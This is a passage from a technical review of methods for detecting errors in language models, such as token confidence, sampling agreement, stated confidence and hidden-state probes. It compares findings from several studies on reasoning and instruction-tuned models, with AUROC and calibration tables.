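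The other two versions learned from a teacher at every token. In the supervised version, right solutions had higher confidence than wrong ones through most of their length, so confidence was useful for stopping bad solutions early. Cutting off solutions whose confidence dropped, until only 30% of the tokens remained, raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 15.1% to 23.7%. The same procedure raised it from 18.8% to 21.7% in the reinforcement-learned version and from 18.5% to 23.5% in the distilled one. But the supervised version's solutions all resembled the teacher's, and the average confidence of right and wrong solutions overlapped too much for filtering to work.

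In the distilled version, token confidence was higher for right solutions early in the solution, but higher for wrong ones later. Averaging over the whole solution combined these opposite patterns.

If position is the problem, measuring confidence only over the part of each solution where it is reliable should help. Li, Du and colleagues used the AIME 2024 curves to choose that part for each version of the model. For the reinforcement-learned version, using the last 40% of each solution raised the accuracy of a vote among the most confident 10% of solutions from 62.8% to 63.3%, and among the most confident 5% from 60.1% to 63.5%. For the distilled version, using the first 60% raised the accuracy of the 10% vote from 53.5% to 55.0%, still below the 58.5% from counting every solution. Position therefore explains only part of the distilled version's failure. These results cover one 7B model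 and only mathematics.

### Sampling-based detectors on reasoning models

In *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested several detectors on six reasoning models, using factual and reading comprehension questions. Three are DeepSeek distillations, trained on solutions from the larger DeepSeek-R1. The others are GLM-Z1-9B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 itself. They also tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with and without a request to think step by step. Each detector that compares samples used five samples drawn at temperature 1.

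SINdex is a variant of semantic entropy. It groups answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and gives less weight to loosely matched groups. RACE is Wang and colleagues' own method, which compares the reasoning as well as the answers. These are AUROCs averaged over four datasets:

| Model | Token entropy | P(True) | Semantic entropy | SINdex | RACE |
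|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distillation, Qwen 7B | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek distillation, Llama 8B | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek distillation, Qwen 14B | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, direct answer | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
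| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, step by step | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Sampled answers from the 14B distillation still contain information about errors, although semantic entropy's score drops from 0.75 on the instruction-tuned 14B model to 0.59 on the distillation. Narrower answers don't seem to explain this drop, because SINdex uses the same kind of evidence and drops only from 0.78 to 0.76. SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between sampled answers and the main one, scores higher on the distillation (0.74) than on the instruction-tuned model answering directly (0.62).

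The more likely cause is how semantic entropy groups answers. When answers run to several sentences, one extra detail is enough to put two of them in different groups. If all five answers land in different groups, the entropy is the same whether the main answer is right or wrong. Pandey and colleagues' higher scores for semantic entropy on reasoning models fit this explanation, since two of their three benchmarks were multiple-choice, where answers are easy to group.

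Wang and colleagues did not test one model before and after reasoning training. The closest pair, the two 14B models, differ in their whole post-training, not only in reasoning training. The study also dropped responses that reached the 2,048-token limit before finishing their reasoning, and these may have been responses to the hardest questions.

### Comparing the reasoning as well as the answers

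Samples can agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, three of four responses from the 7B distilled model mention New York City, but their reasoning differs and contains unsupported claims. A detector based only on the answers would register mostly agreement.

RACE is based on a formula for the joint entropy of the reasoning R and the answer A to a given question:

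H(R, A) = H(R) + H(A) − I(R; A)

I(R; A) is the mutual information between the reasoning and the answer, which measures how closely they are linked. Suppose samples always give the same answer but split evenly between two lines of reasoning. Then H(A) and I(R; A) are both 0, and the joint entropy is H(R) = ln 2, or about 0.69. Semantic entropy would be 0.

Computing these terms directly is impractical, so RACE adds up four approximate scores:

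- how often steps of the main response's reasoning contradict the reasoning in the other samples
- the SINdex score of the answers
- how poorly the main reasoning predicts the other samples' answers
- the share of names and other entities in the original reasoning that drop out of a condensed version

Every score except SINdex uses a condensed version of the reasoning, written by an 8B model trained for the task. Condensing matters because reasoning models explore and abandon many ideas. Wang and colleagues found that adding a comparison of the raw reasoning to SINdex usually lowered AUROC.

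They compared the scores on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts:

| Model | Answers only (SINdex) | Reasoning only | All four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distillation, Qwen 7B | 0.745 | 0.750 | 0.776 |
| DeepSeek distillation, Llama 8B | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.786 |
| DeepSeek distillation, Qwen 14B | 0.762 | 0.798 | 0.797 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 0.742 | 0.768 | 0.779 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.782 | 0.795 | 0.810 |

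Contradictions between lines of reasoning were a better signal of error than disagreement between answers on all five models, though by only 0.005 on two of them. Combining the scores helped on every model except the 14B distillation, where the reasoning score alone did as well as the combination.

Averaged over the four datasets, RACE improves on SINdex by 0.02 to 0.05 on the reasoning models, though on QwQ-32B's answers to SQuAD questions it scored 0.774, below both SINdex (0.792) and semantic entropy (0.803). RACE also improves on SINdex by 0.02 to 0.03 on the non-reasoning model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so part of the gain does not come from reasoning training.

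RACE's other steps add little time compared with sampling. In a timing test on the 8B distillation, generating the five additional responses in parallel took 40% longer than generating one response, and the full RACE procedure took 49% longer. However, RACE's full set of scores requires the text of the reasoning, so it is available only for models that show that text.

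## What reasoning training does to stated confidence and probes

Reasoning models' stated confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones better than instruction-tuned models' does. It is also better calibrated on mathematics, science and ordinary trivia, but at 14B and 32B it can be worse calibrated on obscure facts. Probes still detect errors in reasoning models, but only slightly better than a classifier that reads just the reasoning text.

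### Two studies with opposite conclusions

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models built on the same four 32B backbones. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two factual and four from MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA (graduate-level multiple choice). It then placed its confidence in one of ten bins, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC. The paper reports identical results for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode on every dataset, probably because of a copying error. Without those two models, the count is 21 of 24.

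In all three exceptions, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC on multiple-choice questions. Yoon and colleagues explain that when its own answer was missing from the options, it chose the nearest one and reported 85% confidence instead of 95%. They call this advantage unearned, but a missing answer is good evidence of a mistake, so the model's confidence did rank correct answers above wrong ones more reliably, even if that advantage would vanish on questions without options.

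In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared supervised reasoning training with reinforcement learning. Their supervised models were the DeepSeek distillations of Qwen at 14B and 32B. At those sizes, their reinforcement-learned models were trained further from these distillations with rewards for right answers, in coding at 14B and in mathematics at 32B. On mathematics, science and logic puzzles, ECE fell with supervised reasoning training and fell again with reinforcement learning. On two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and FreshQA, the supervised models were worse calibrated than the instruction-tuned ones, and reinforcement learning recovered some of the loss. Zeng and colleagues call this decline and partial recovery a U-shape.

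Both studies tested the same three 32B checkpoints: Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the DeepSeek distillation of Qwen 32B, and Skywork's reinforcement-learned continuation of that distillation. Each cell gives the three in that order:

| Benchmark | Study | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Yoon and colleagues | 72% / 73% / 74% | 0.129 / 0.042 / 0.052 | 0.769 / 0.782 / 0.795 |
| NonambigQA | Yoon and colleagues | 52% / 49% / 47% | 0.297 / 0.195 / 0.219 | 0.720 / 0.749 / 0.759 |
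| FreshQA | Zeng and colleagues | 35% / 36% / 36% | 0.438 / 0.483 / 0.442 | 0.732 / 0.769 / 0.789 |
| SimpleQA | Zeng and colleagues | 5% / 7% / 7% | 0.623 / 0.702 / 0.624 | 0.615 / 0.611 / 0.615 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Zeng and colleagues | 39% / 63% / 64% | 0.411 / 0.217 / 0.174 | 0.603 / 0.798 / 0.790 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Zeng and colleagues | 10% / 66% / 51% | 0.752 / 0.240 / 0.183 | 0.695 / 0.813 / 0.928 |

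The studies' AUROC results are mostly consistent. AUROC rises from the instruction-tuned to the reinforcement-learned model on three of the four factual sets and stays flat on SimpleQA. The ECE results conflict, since the distilled model has a lower ECE than the instruction-tuned one on TriviaQA and NonambigQA but a higher ECE on FreshQA and SimpleQA.

### Training method, task or prompt

Training method cannot explain the opposite results, because they came from the same three checkpoints. These checkpoints don't form a single training sequence, since the distilled model started from the Qwen2.5 base model. The higher ECE on factual questions is therefore a difference between two separately trained models, not damage that distillation did to the instruction-tuned one.

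Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only on questions a model attempted, which complicates the comparison because it ignores how well a model chooses which questions to decline. Over the two factual sets, the 32B instruction-tuned model declined 2,492 questions, the distilled model 76 and the reinforcement-learned model 63. Declining is a report of low confidence, and the instruction-tuned model's choices were informative. The distilled model got 3.7% right on the questions that the instruction-tuned model had declined, compared with 17.5% on those that both attempted.

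They also compared the models on the questions that both the instruction-tuned and the reasoning models attempted. As with Tao and colleagues' Qwen3 models, adding accuracy to ECE gives roughly the average stated confidence:

| Models | Measure | Instruction-tuned | Supervised reasoning | Reinforcement-learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | Accuracy | 12.5% | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| 14B | ECE | 0.598 | 0.692 | 0.684 |
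| 14B | Accuracy + ECE | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.784 |
| 32B | Accuracy | 17.4% | 17.5% | 17.1% |
| 32B | ECE | 0.591 | 0.640 | 0.600 |
| 32B | Accuracy + ECE | 0.765 | 0.815 | 0.771 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Accuracy | 27.5% | – | 34.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | ECE | 0.496 | – | 0.317 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Accuracy + ECE | 0.771 | – | 0.663 |

At 32B, accuracy hardly changes, so the U-shape comes from average confidence rising from about 77% to 82% and falling back. At 14B, reinforcement learning recovered almost nothing. DeepSeek-R1, which is far larger than 70B, was more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 and about 11 points less confident. Yoon and colleagues likewise report that the calibration gap between reasoning and ordinary models widens with size. But R1 is not a direct continuation of V3, and its developers trained it differently from the smaller models, so size may not be the cause.

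The prompts probably account for part of the conflict. In Yoon and colleagues' test, the distilled model's average confidence on NonambigQA was at most 0.69, and it got 49% of the questions right. In Zeng and colleagues' test, its average confidence was about 0.82, and it got 17.5% right. Zeng and colleagues' prompt asked for a percentage and included a sample reply with 80% confidence, close to the averages in the table. Zhang and colleagues found that example scores can shift stated confidence.

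However, Zeng and colleagues still measured a higher ECE for the distilled 32B model than for the instruction-tuned one on both factual sets when they tried two alternative prompts. Yoon and colleagues varied the confidence format and the decoding method, and reasoning models stayed better calibrated. The difference in tasks therefore probably explains why the two studies found opposite effects. Reasoning lowers a 32B model's confidence to a more realistic level on questions it can often answer, but the distilled model attempts nearly every question about obscure facts and remains confident. Running one prompt on all four factual sets would test this explanation.

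### The slow-thinking experiments

Yoon and colleagues attribute reasoning models' better calibration to slow thinking, in which a model considers alternatives, checks its answer and backtracks. They cut off each model's reasoning at every tenth of its length and asked for an answer and a confidence each time. In most cases, the reasoning models' calibration and ranking improved steadily as the reasoning went on. Ordinary models showed no consistent improvement, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before any reasoning.

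They also edited the distilled 32B model's reasoning and asked it for its confidence again. GPT-4.1 removed either the hedging phrases or the alternatives and backtracking, leaving a straight argument for the final answer:

| Reasoning given to the model | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the passage assessing its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
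| Without hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives made ECE about as bad as having no reasoning, so they seem to produce nearly all of the calibration gain. They matter less for ranking, since the straight argument alone kept about half of the AUROC gain on TriviaQA and more than four-fifths on NonambigQA. Removing the hedges worsened ECE but improved AUROC, because the model then reported almost only 95% or 65%, and reported 65% mostly for wrong answers. Hedging words thus seem to lower stated confidence without helping to rank the answers.

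The third experiment tested whether slow thinking requires reasoning training. Yoon and colleagues gave three ordinary models three examples of the distilled model's reasoning on TriviaQA questions. ECE, Brier score and AUROC improved for every model on both factual sets. The largest change was for GLM-4, whose ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA.

Part of this gain comes from a weak baseline. The same ordinary models had ranked their answers better in the main comparison than they did under the ordinary prompt in this experiment. Each cell gives the AUROC on TriviaQA, then on NonambigQA:

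| Model | Main comparison | Ordinary prompt in this experiment | With slow-thinking examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.769 / 0.720 | 0.714 / 0.658 | 0.784 / 0.696 |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.675 / 0.643 | 0.631 / 0.573 | 0.796 / 0.715 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 0.749 / 0.721 | 0.712 / 0.670 | 0.798 / 0.759 |

Slow thinking raised AUROC by an average of 0.10 over the experiment's own baseline but by only 0.045 over the main comparison, and Qwen2.5 did worse with it on NonambigQA. The result shows that an ordinary model can get much of the benefit from its prompt. But when Yoon and colleagues made reasoning models reason for longer by appending "Wait,", calibration did not reliably improve.

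### Why low confidence stays rare

Reasoning models still seldom express doubt. The distilled 32B model rarely reported less than 55% confidence on TriviaQA. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found the same pattern in three newer models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. They sampled ten responses to each question in a mathematics training set, and fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5. Stated confidence clustered at a few high values whether the answer was right or wrong. The paper calls this starting distribution the confidence prior.

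They then trained Qwen3-8B further with a reward for right answers only, and separately with a reward that also depends on stated confidence:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer receives a reward of −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%, so the model should gain by reporting its true chance of being right.

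The prior slows this learning because reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that the model samples. Wang, Luo and colleagues show that the update to each value is proportional to the model's current probability of reporting it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right and reports a confidence of either 0.95 or 0.30, with expected penalties of 0.63 and 0.21. If it reports each value half the time, the update towards 0.30 is 0.106. If it reports 0.30 only 2% of the time, the update is 0.008, about 13 times smaller.

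CalibSFT, a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, is meant to widen the prior. It samples 50 responses per question and sets each one's confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 40% of the responses are right, the targets are 0.7 for right responses and 0.2 for wrong ones. Training uses every target value equally often and never teaches the model to imitate the reasoning of wrong responses.

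The table averages eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others, mostly factual questions that the training did not cover:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Maths: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for right answers only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
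| Reward that includes confidence | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then that reward | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The second row is a cleaner test of reinforcement learning than the U-shape because it compares one model before and after training. Rewarding only right answers improved ECE slightly on mathematics, where accuracy rose, and worsened it on the other questions. This doesn't support Zeng and colleagues' suggestion that the calibration benefits of reinforcement learning carry over to other subjects. But Qwen3-8B had already had reasoning training before the experiment, so a first round of such training might have a larger effect.

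Supervised training on confidence targets improved calibration more than it improved how well confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones. CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE on the other questions but lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. With both training stages, AUROC on those questions reached only 0.713. Wang, Luo and colleagues also say that AUROC did not increase while they trained with the confidence reward, but in their test results it rose from 0.719 to 0.824 on mathematics.

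### Chain-of-thought prompting and error detectors

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning also disturbs detectors that don't rely on the model's own reports. Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out steps before its answer but doesn't change its weights, so the study measures the effect of reasoning text, not reasoning training.

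They used three such prompts, four models, four datasets, two ways of grading answers and eight detectors. AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 runs they counted. They conclude that detectors based on consistency between samples were the most robust, and that those based on internal states or self-evaluation degraded more.

Their results by detector give a different picture for internal states. They did not test stated confidence on every model and dataset, so it has fewer runs, and the real total is below 768:

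| Detector | What it uses | Runs in which AUROC fell |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized certainty | Stated confidence | 42 of 54 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt version | The model's judgement of whether its samples support the answer | 68 of 96 |
| Sharpness | Token probabilities adjusted by internal activations | 68 of 96 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 64 of 96 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | Contradictions between samples | 56 of 96 |
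| Hidden score | Spread of one response's hidden states | 53 of 96 |
| EigenScore | Spread of hidden states across samples | 48 of 96 |
| Attention score | Attention weights | 41 of 96 |

Self-evaluation and scores based on token probabilities fell most often. The hidden and attention scores fell about as often as the two consistency scores. Cheng and colleagues' claim about internal states therefore depends on counting perplexity as an internal signal, and perplexity measures much the same thing as token confidence.

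The size of the changes also depends on the model. These AUROCs average three factual datasets and both ways of grading, without a reasoning prompt and then with a plain request to think step by step:

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized certainty | 0.701 → 0.627 | 0.634 → 0.563 |
| Perplexity | 0.713 → 0.693 | 0.716 → 0.706 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | 0.634 → 0.637 | 0.653 → 0.622 |
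| EigenScore | 0.686 → 0.667 | 0.706 → 0.731 |
| Hidden score | 0.637 → 0.608 | 0.639 → 0.671 |
| Attention score | 0.603 → 0.572 | 0.576 → 0.648 |

Stated confidence lost about 0.07 at both sizes. In one example, a model's certainty in a wrong answer about Walter Matthau's first film rose from 0.2 to 1.0 after a reasoning prompt led it to add that the answer came from reliable sources. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that ordinary step-by-step reasoning does not improve stated confidence unless the model also considers alternatives.

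The hidden and attention scores fell by 0.03 at 8B and rose at 70B. Even a small fall is evidence against the simplest version of the stability hypothesis, in which internal signals don't depend on what the model writes. But it is weak evidence about probes, because both scores are fixed formulas that use no labels, while a probe could learn new weights for hidden states recorded after reasoning. Cheng and colleagues also took their layers from earlier papers instead of choosing them separately for each model.

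Two other problems affect all their comparisons. First, reasoning removes errors, and the errors that remain may be harder to detect. In a preliminary test on ARC science questions, the 8B Llama model's accuracy rose from 90.5% to 97.7%, which leaves about 27 wrong answers out of 1,172. The AUROC of its token probabilities fell from 0.860 to 0.774, but the two values are calculated on different sets of errors. Second, none of the AUROCs in their main tables is below 0.5, although dozens are just above it, so they probably reversed any score that ranked answers backwards. That would hide the kind of reversal that Li, Du and colleagues found in token confidence after reinforcement learning.

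The study's closest test of the effect of training compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a DeepSeek distillation of Llama 8B. On the same three datasets, the hidden score averaged 0.554 for the distilled model with reasoning and 0.608 for the instruction-tuned model. Turning off the distilled model's reasoning changed its score by less than 0.01. The gap between the models is larger, but they differ in all of their post-training and make different errors.

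### Probes and the text of the reasoning

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained probes on Qwen3 4B and 8B's own errors on hard mathematics problems, with the models in thinking mode. Their probe is a small transformer that reads hidden states from two layers, at one position per step, and predicts whether the final answer will be right.

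The probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 at both sizes. A baseline that used 11 features of the reasoning text, such as how often the model checks its work and how long its sentences are, reached 0.78 at 4B and 0.77 at 8B. The probe's lead of about 0.035 was statistically significant, but smaller than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to require as evidence that a probe uses information in the hidden states. However, adding the probe's score to the text features raised AUROC, so the hidden states probably contain information that those features miss.

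The probe's lead is similar to the gains that Li, Ma and Wang measured on multiple-choice questions for ordinary models. It gives no sign that reasoning training removes or increases a probe's advantage. A long reasoning trace does give a text classifier more text to use than a short answer, which helps anyone who can read the trace but not the activations.

Subhnil and colleagues then asked which errors the probe misses. They restarted the model 8 or 16 times from points along each failed attempt and counted how often it reached the right answer. This sorted the failures into three types:

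- a capability gap, in which the model almost never succeeded, even from the start
- a point of no return, in which success was possible until one step made it very unlikely
- a near miss, in which success stayed possible throughout

At 8B, the probe gave at least a 50% chance of being right to 81% of the points of no return and 47% of the near misses. The share for capability gaps, the most common error type, was within two percentage points of the share for points of no return. These shares depend on the 50% cutoff, and because most attempts were correct, a calibrated probe will seldom give a chance below it. The difference between the types is more informative, and it remained after controlling for trace length, difficulty and two other variables. It was much smaller at 4B.

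Two probes on the same hidden states tended to rank points of no return and near misses in opposite orders. The first gave a point of no return a higher score than a near miss 76% of the time. The second, trained on how often restarted attempts succeeded, did so 40% of the time. What a probe misses therefore depends on its training as well as on the model. Finding the exact step that ruined an attempt was harder still. At 4B, a probe trained to do this never beat a rule that guesses a late step in ten runs.

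### Detecting a mistake and predicting a wrong answer

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested whether a probe that detects a mistake in the model's context also predicts that the model will answer wrongly. They used arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the model's earlier answer to one step with a wrong value. Suppose a tank holds 240 litres and loses 15 litres a minute for six minutes. The clean conversation says 90 litres have drained, and the corrupted one says 91. The model must then work out how much is left.

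A linear probe trained to tell clean conversations from corrupted ones reached an AUROC above 0.98 in all five Qwen and Llama variants tested, which ranged from 3B to 8B and included Qwen3-4B with and without thinking mode. The probe still worked when whole problems or a whole type of error were held out of training. Among the corrupted conversations, however, its score was near chance at separating those in which the model went on to give the wrong answer, 149 litres, from those in which it recovered and gave 150.

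A model's hidden states can contain information that the model doesn't use, and this was still true with thinking turned on. But Goel and colleagues tested for failure with a probe they had trained to detect corruption. If every corrupted conversation gets a score near 1, the small differences between scores may be unrelated to the outcome. A probe trained directly on final correctness might do better, as Subhnil and colleagues' probe did on harder problems, so the result doesn't show that the hidden states lack information about failure. The near-perfect detection of corruption is also little evidence about a model's own errors, because the model didn't write the wrong value, just as it didn't write the false statements in Wu and Wei's Truth task.

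Stated confidence did not predict wrong answers either. When Goel and colleagues required a confidence score in a fixed format, the models used only two values, and the error rate was about the same for both. Scores based on token probabilities reached an AUROC of at most 0.70 even at detecting the corruption. One of them fell to 0.308 for Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, because the model's output was less uncertain after a corrupted step than after a clean one.

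## The three signals ranked on the same questions

Ghosh and colleagues scored all three signals on the same questions. Sampling agreement separated right answers from wrong ones best, followed by the probe and then stated confidence. The study used small models and trained its probe in a way that put it at a disadvantage. In other studies, the probe usually ranks first. Several choices of method can also reverse the order, even with the same models.

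### Five Qwen2.5 models and 842 shared questions

Ghosh and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and pass criteria before they ran the study. They tested instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models at 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B, and the 7B base model. Each model answered 500 questions from each of six sets. Three sets test factual recall: PopQA questions about popular subjects, PopQA questions about obscure subjects, and SimpleQA. The other three test math: GSM8K school problems, easy MATH competition problems, and hard MATH competition problems. Each of the 30 pairings of a model with a question set is one cell.

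Each cell had 300 questions for training, 100 for calibration and 100 for testing. Sampling agreement came from ten answers drawn at a temperature of 0.8, which took about ten times as much computation as a single answer. Only 842 test questions, from 10 of the 30 cells, had all three signals, and none of these questions came from the base model. The models answered 28% of them correctly.

The last row of the table is an added baseline, a forecaster that reports 28% for every question:

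| Signal | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |
| Always 28% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.202 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE of the three signals but the worst Brier score. The baseline has a perfect ECE even though it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all, and stated confidence behaved somewhat like it. In 9 of the 10 cells, the calibrated stated confidence never rose above 0.50, so it stayed fairly close to the average accuracy. Sampling agreement took more extreme values. Its reliability was 0.006 worse than that of stated confidence, but its resolution was 0.032 better, a difference about five times as large.

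The lead in ECE is also fragile. With ten bins, stated confidence and the probe are 0.001 apart. When Ghosh and colleagues used every test question available for each signal, the three ECEs were between 0.036 and 0.043, and the confidence interval for the largest gap included zero. The data did not support their prediction that sampling agreement would be the best calibrated and stated confidence the worst.

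### How calibration within cells affects the figures

The low ECE of stated confidence was measured after calibration. Ghosh and colleagues calibrated each signal within each cell, so the calibrated scores reflect how hard the cell is. Suppose two equally large cells have accuracies of 0.10 and 0.46, and stated confidence can't separate right from wrong answers within either. Calibration would then assign 0.10 to every question in the first cell and 0.46 to every question in the second. The average accuracy is 0.28, so the pooled resolution would be 0.18², or 0.032, which is as much as stated confidence achieved in the study.

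The correlations suggest that something like this happened. The rank correlation between stated confidence and the probe's score was 0.086 before calibration and 0.83 after it. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the higher figure mostly to differences in difficulty between cells. All three signals got the same help, so the gaps between their resolutions are more trustworthy than the resolutions themselves.

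A fixed cutoff created another misleading pattern. When 0.5 separated low from high confidence, the study found 86 questions with low stated confidence and high sampling agreement, and only 9 with the reverse. Calibrated stated confidence hardly ever passed 0.5, so almost no question could fall in the second group, and the imbalance is not evidence of underconfidence. On average, the two scores differed by 0.006.

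### A probe trained to predict disagreement

The probe's second place is weak evidence of how well probes can detect errors. Ghosh and colleagues trained it to predict whether the ten samples would disagree more than they did on the median question in the cell. The probe therefore estimates sampling agreement with less computation, and was unlikely to outperform it. It also used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In Orgad and colleagues' experiments, probes that used the hidden state at the end of the answer had AUROCs about 0.1 higher than probes that used the hidden state at the end of the question.

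The study also measured the depth at which probes become predictive. It tested probes at 21 depths, spaced 5% apart, and defined a probe's onset as the first depth where its AUROC was at least 0.65 and remained so at the next depth. In factual recall, nine of eleven valid cells had their onset at 5% of the depth, in the first or second layer. The average onset was 7% for recall and 28% for mathematics.

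This difference is less certain than it looks. The pre-registered test used only five depths and gave a gap of 14 percentage points (p = 0.052, exact test). Ghosh and colleagues designed the finer sweep after seeing that result. It gave a gap of 21 points (p = 0.004), which shrinks to 13 without GSM8K. Hard MATH problems also had early onsets, so the contrast isn't simply between recall and reasoning.

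The early signal may come from the wording of the questions, since the TF-IDF word classifier did at least as well as the probe at the onset layer in 9 of the 11 recall cells. But the probe at its best layer beat the word classifier in all 24 valid cells, by an average of 0.07 in recall and 0.15 in mathematics. Those margins are somewhat inflated because the best of 21 depths was chosen on the same questions used to measure the margins.

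Model size did not predict the onset (rank correlation −0.22, confidence interval −0.56 to 0.21). In Wu and Wei's study, larger models gave better probes for supplied true and false statements, but that result concerns accuracy rather than onset, and the probes had a different task.

The base model's near-constant use of two confidence labels ruled out the planned comparison with the instruction-tuned 7B model, but the probe results allow a smaller one. Each cell shows the AUROC of the probe at its best layer, then that of the word classifier:

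| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA, popular | 0.925 / 0.791 | 0.879 / 0.838 |
| PopQA, obscure | 0.936 / 0.883 | 0.863 / 0.788 |
| SimpleQA | 0.840 / 0.719 | 0.853 / 0.802 |
| GSM8K | 0.745 / 0.495 | 0.718 / 0.627 |
| MATH, easy | 0.832 / 0.695 | 0.767 / 0.716 |

The base model's probe scores higher on four of the five sets, and its average lead over the word classifier is 0.14, compared with 0.06 for the tuned model. With about 100 questions per cell, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so no single difference is strong evidence. The overall pattern is weak evidence that tuning makes a model's disagreements harder to predict from its hidden states, but it is not direct evidence about errors.

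### Three ways of asking for confidence

Stated confidence came last under a prompt that asked for one of five labels. The study also used a prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 100 and one that offered a choice between answering, for 1 point if right and −2 if wrong, and passing for 0. The labels barely correlated with the replies to these two prompts, which had a slightly negative correlation with each other (−0.07). The researchers had required a correlation of at least 0.60 for every pair.

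The scoring rule shows how inconsistent the replies were. A model with a chance p of being right expects to earn

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

from answering, which is positive whenever p is above two-thirds. At 90% confidence the expected score is 0.7, so the model should always answer. Yet among the replies that gave 90 or more, the same model chose to pass 26.8% of the time. At least one of the two responses can't reflect its real chance of being right.

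*Calibration Is Not Enough* measured the same problem as a standard deviation. The average standard deviation of a model's stated confidence in equivalent answers was 0.014 when the researchers reworded only the request for an answer, and 0.087 when they used seven wordings of the request for confidence. When a comparison uses only one confidence prompt, the rank of stated confidence therefore depends partly on that prompt.

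### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

*Calibration Is Not Enough* compared ten confidence scores on 11 models, using short factual questions from Natural Questions, SciQ, TriviaQA and PopQA. It left out sampling agreement because its own new measures already compare a model's confidence across samples. The table averages its results over the four datasets, for six of the ten scores:

| Score | AUROC, instruction-tuned | AUROC, reasoning | ECE, instruction-tuned | ECE, reasoning |
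|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the answer | 0.758 | 0.770 | 0.200 | 0.203 |
| P(True) | 0.735 | 0.758 | 0.265 | 0.305 |
| Average token probability | 0.728 | 0.775 | 0.298 | 0.248 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.693 | 0.733 | 0.108 | 0.128 |
| Stated confidence | 0.615 | 0.670 | 0.400 | 0.493 |
| Hidden score | 0.570 | 0.575 | 0.040 | 0.035 |

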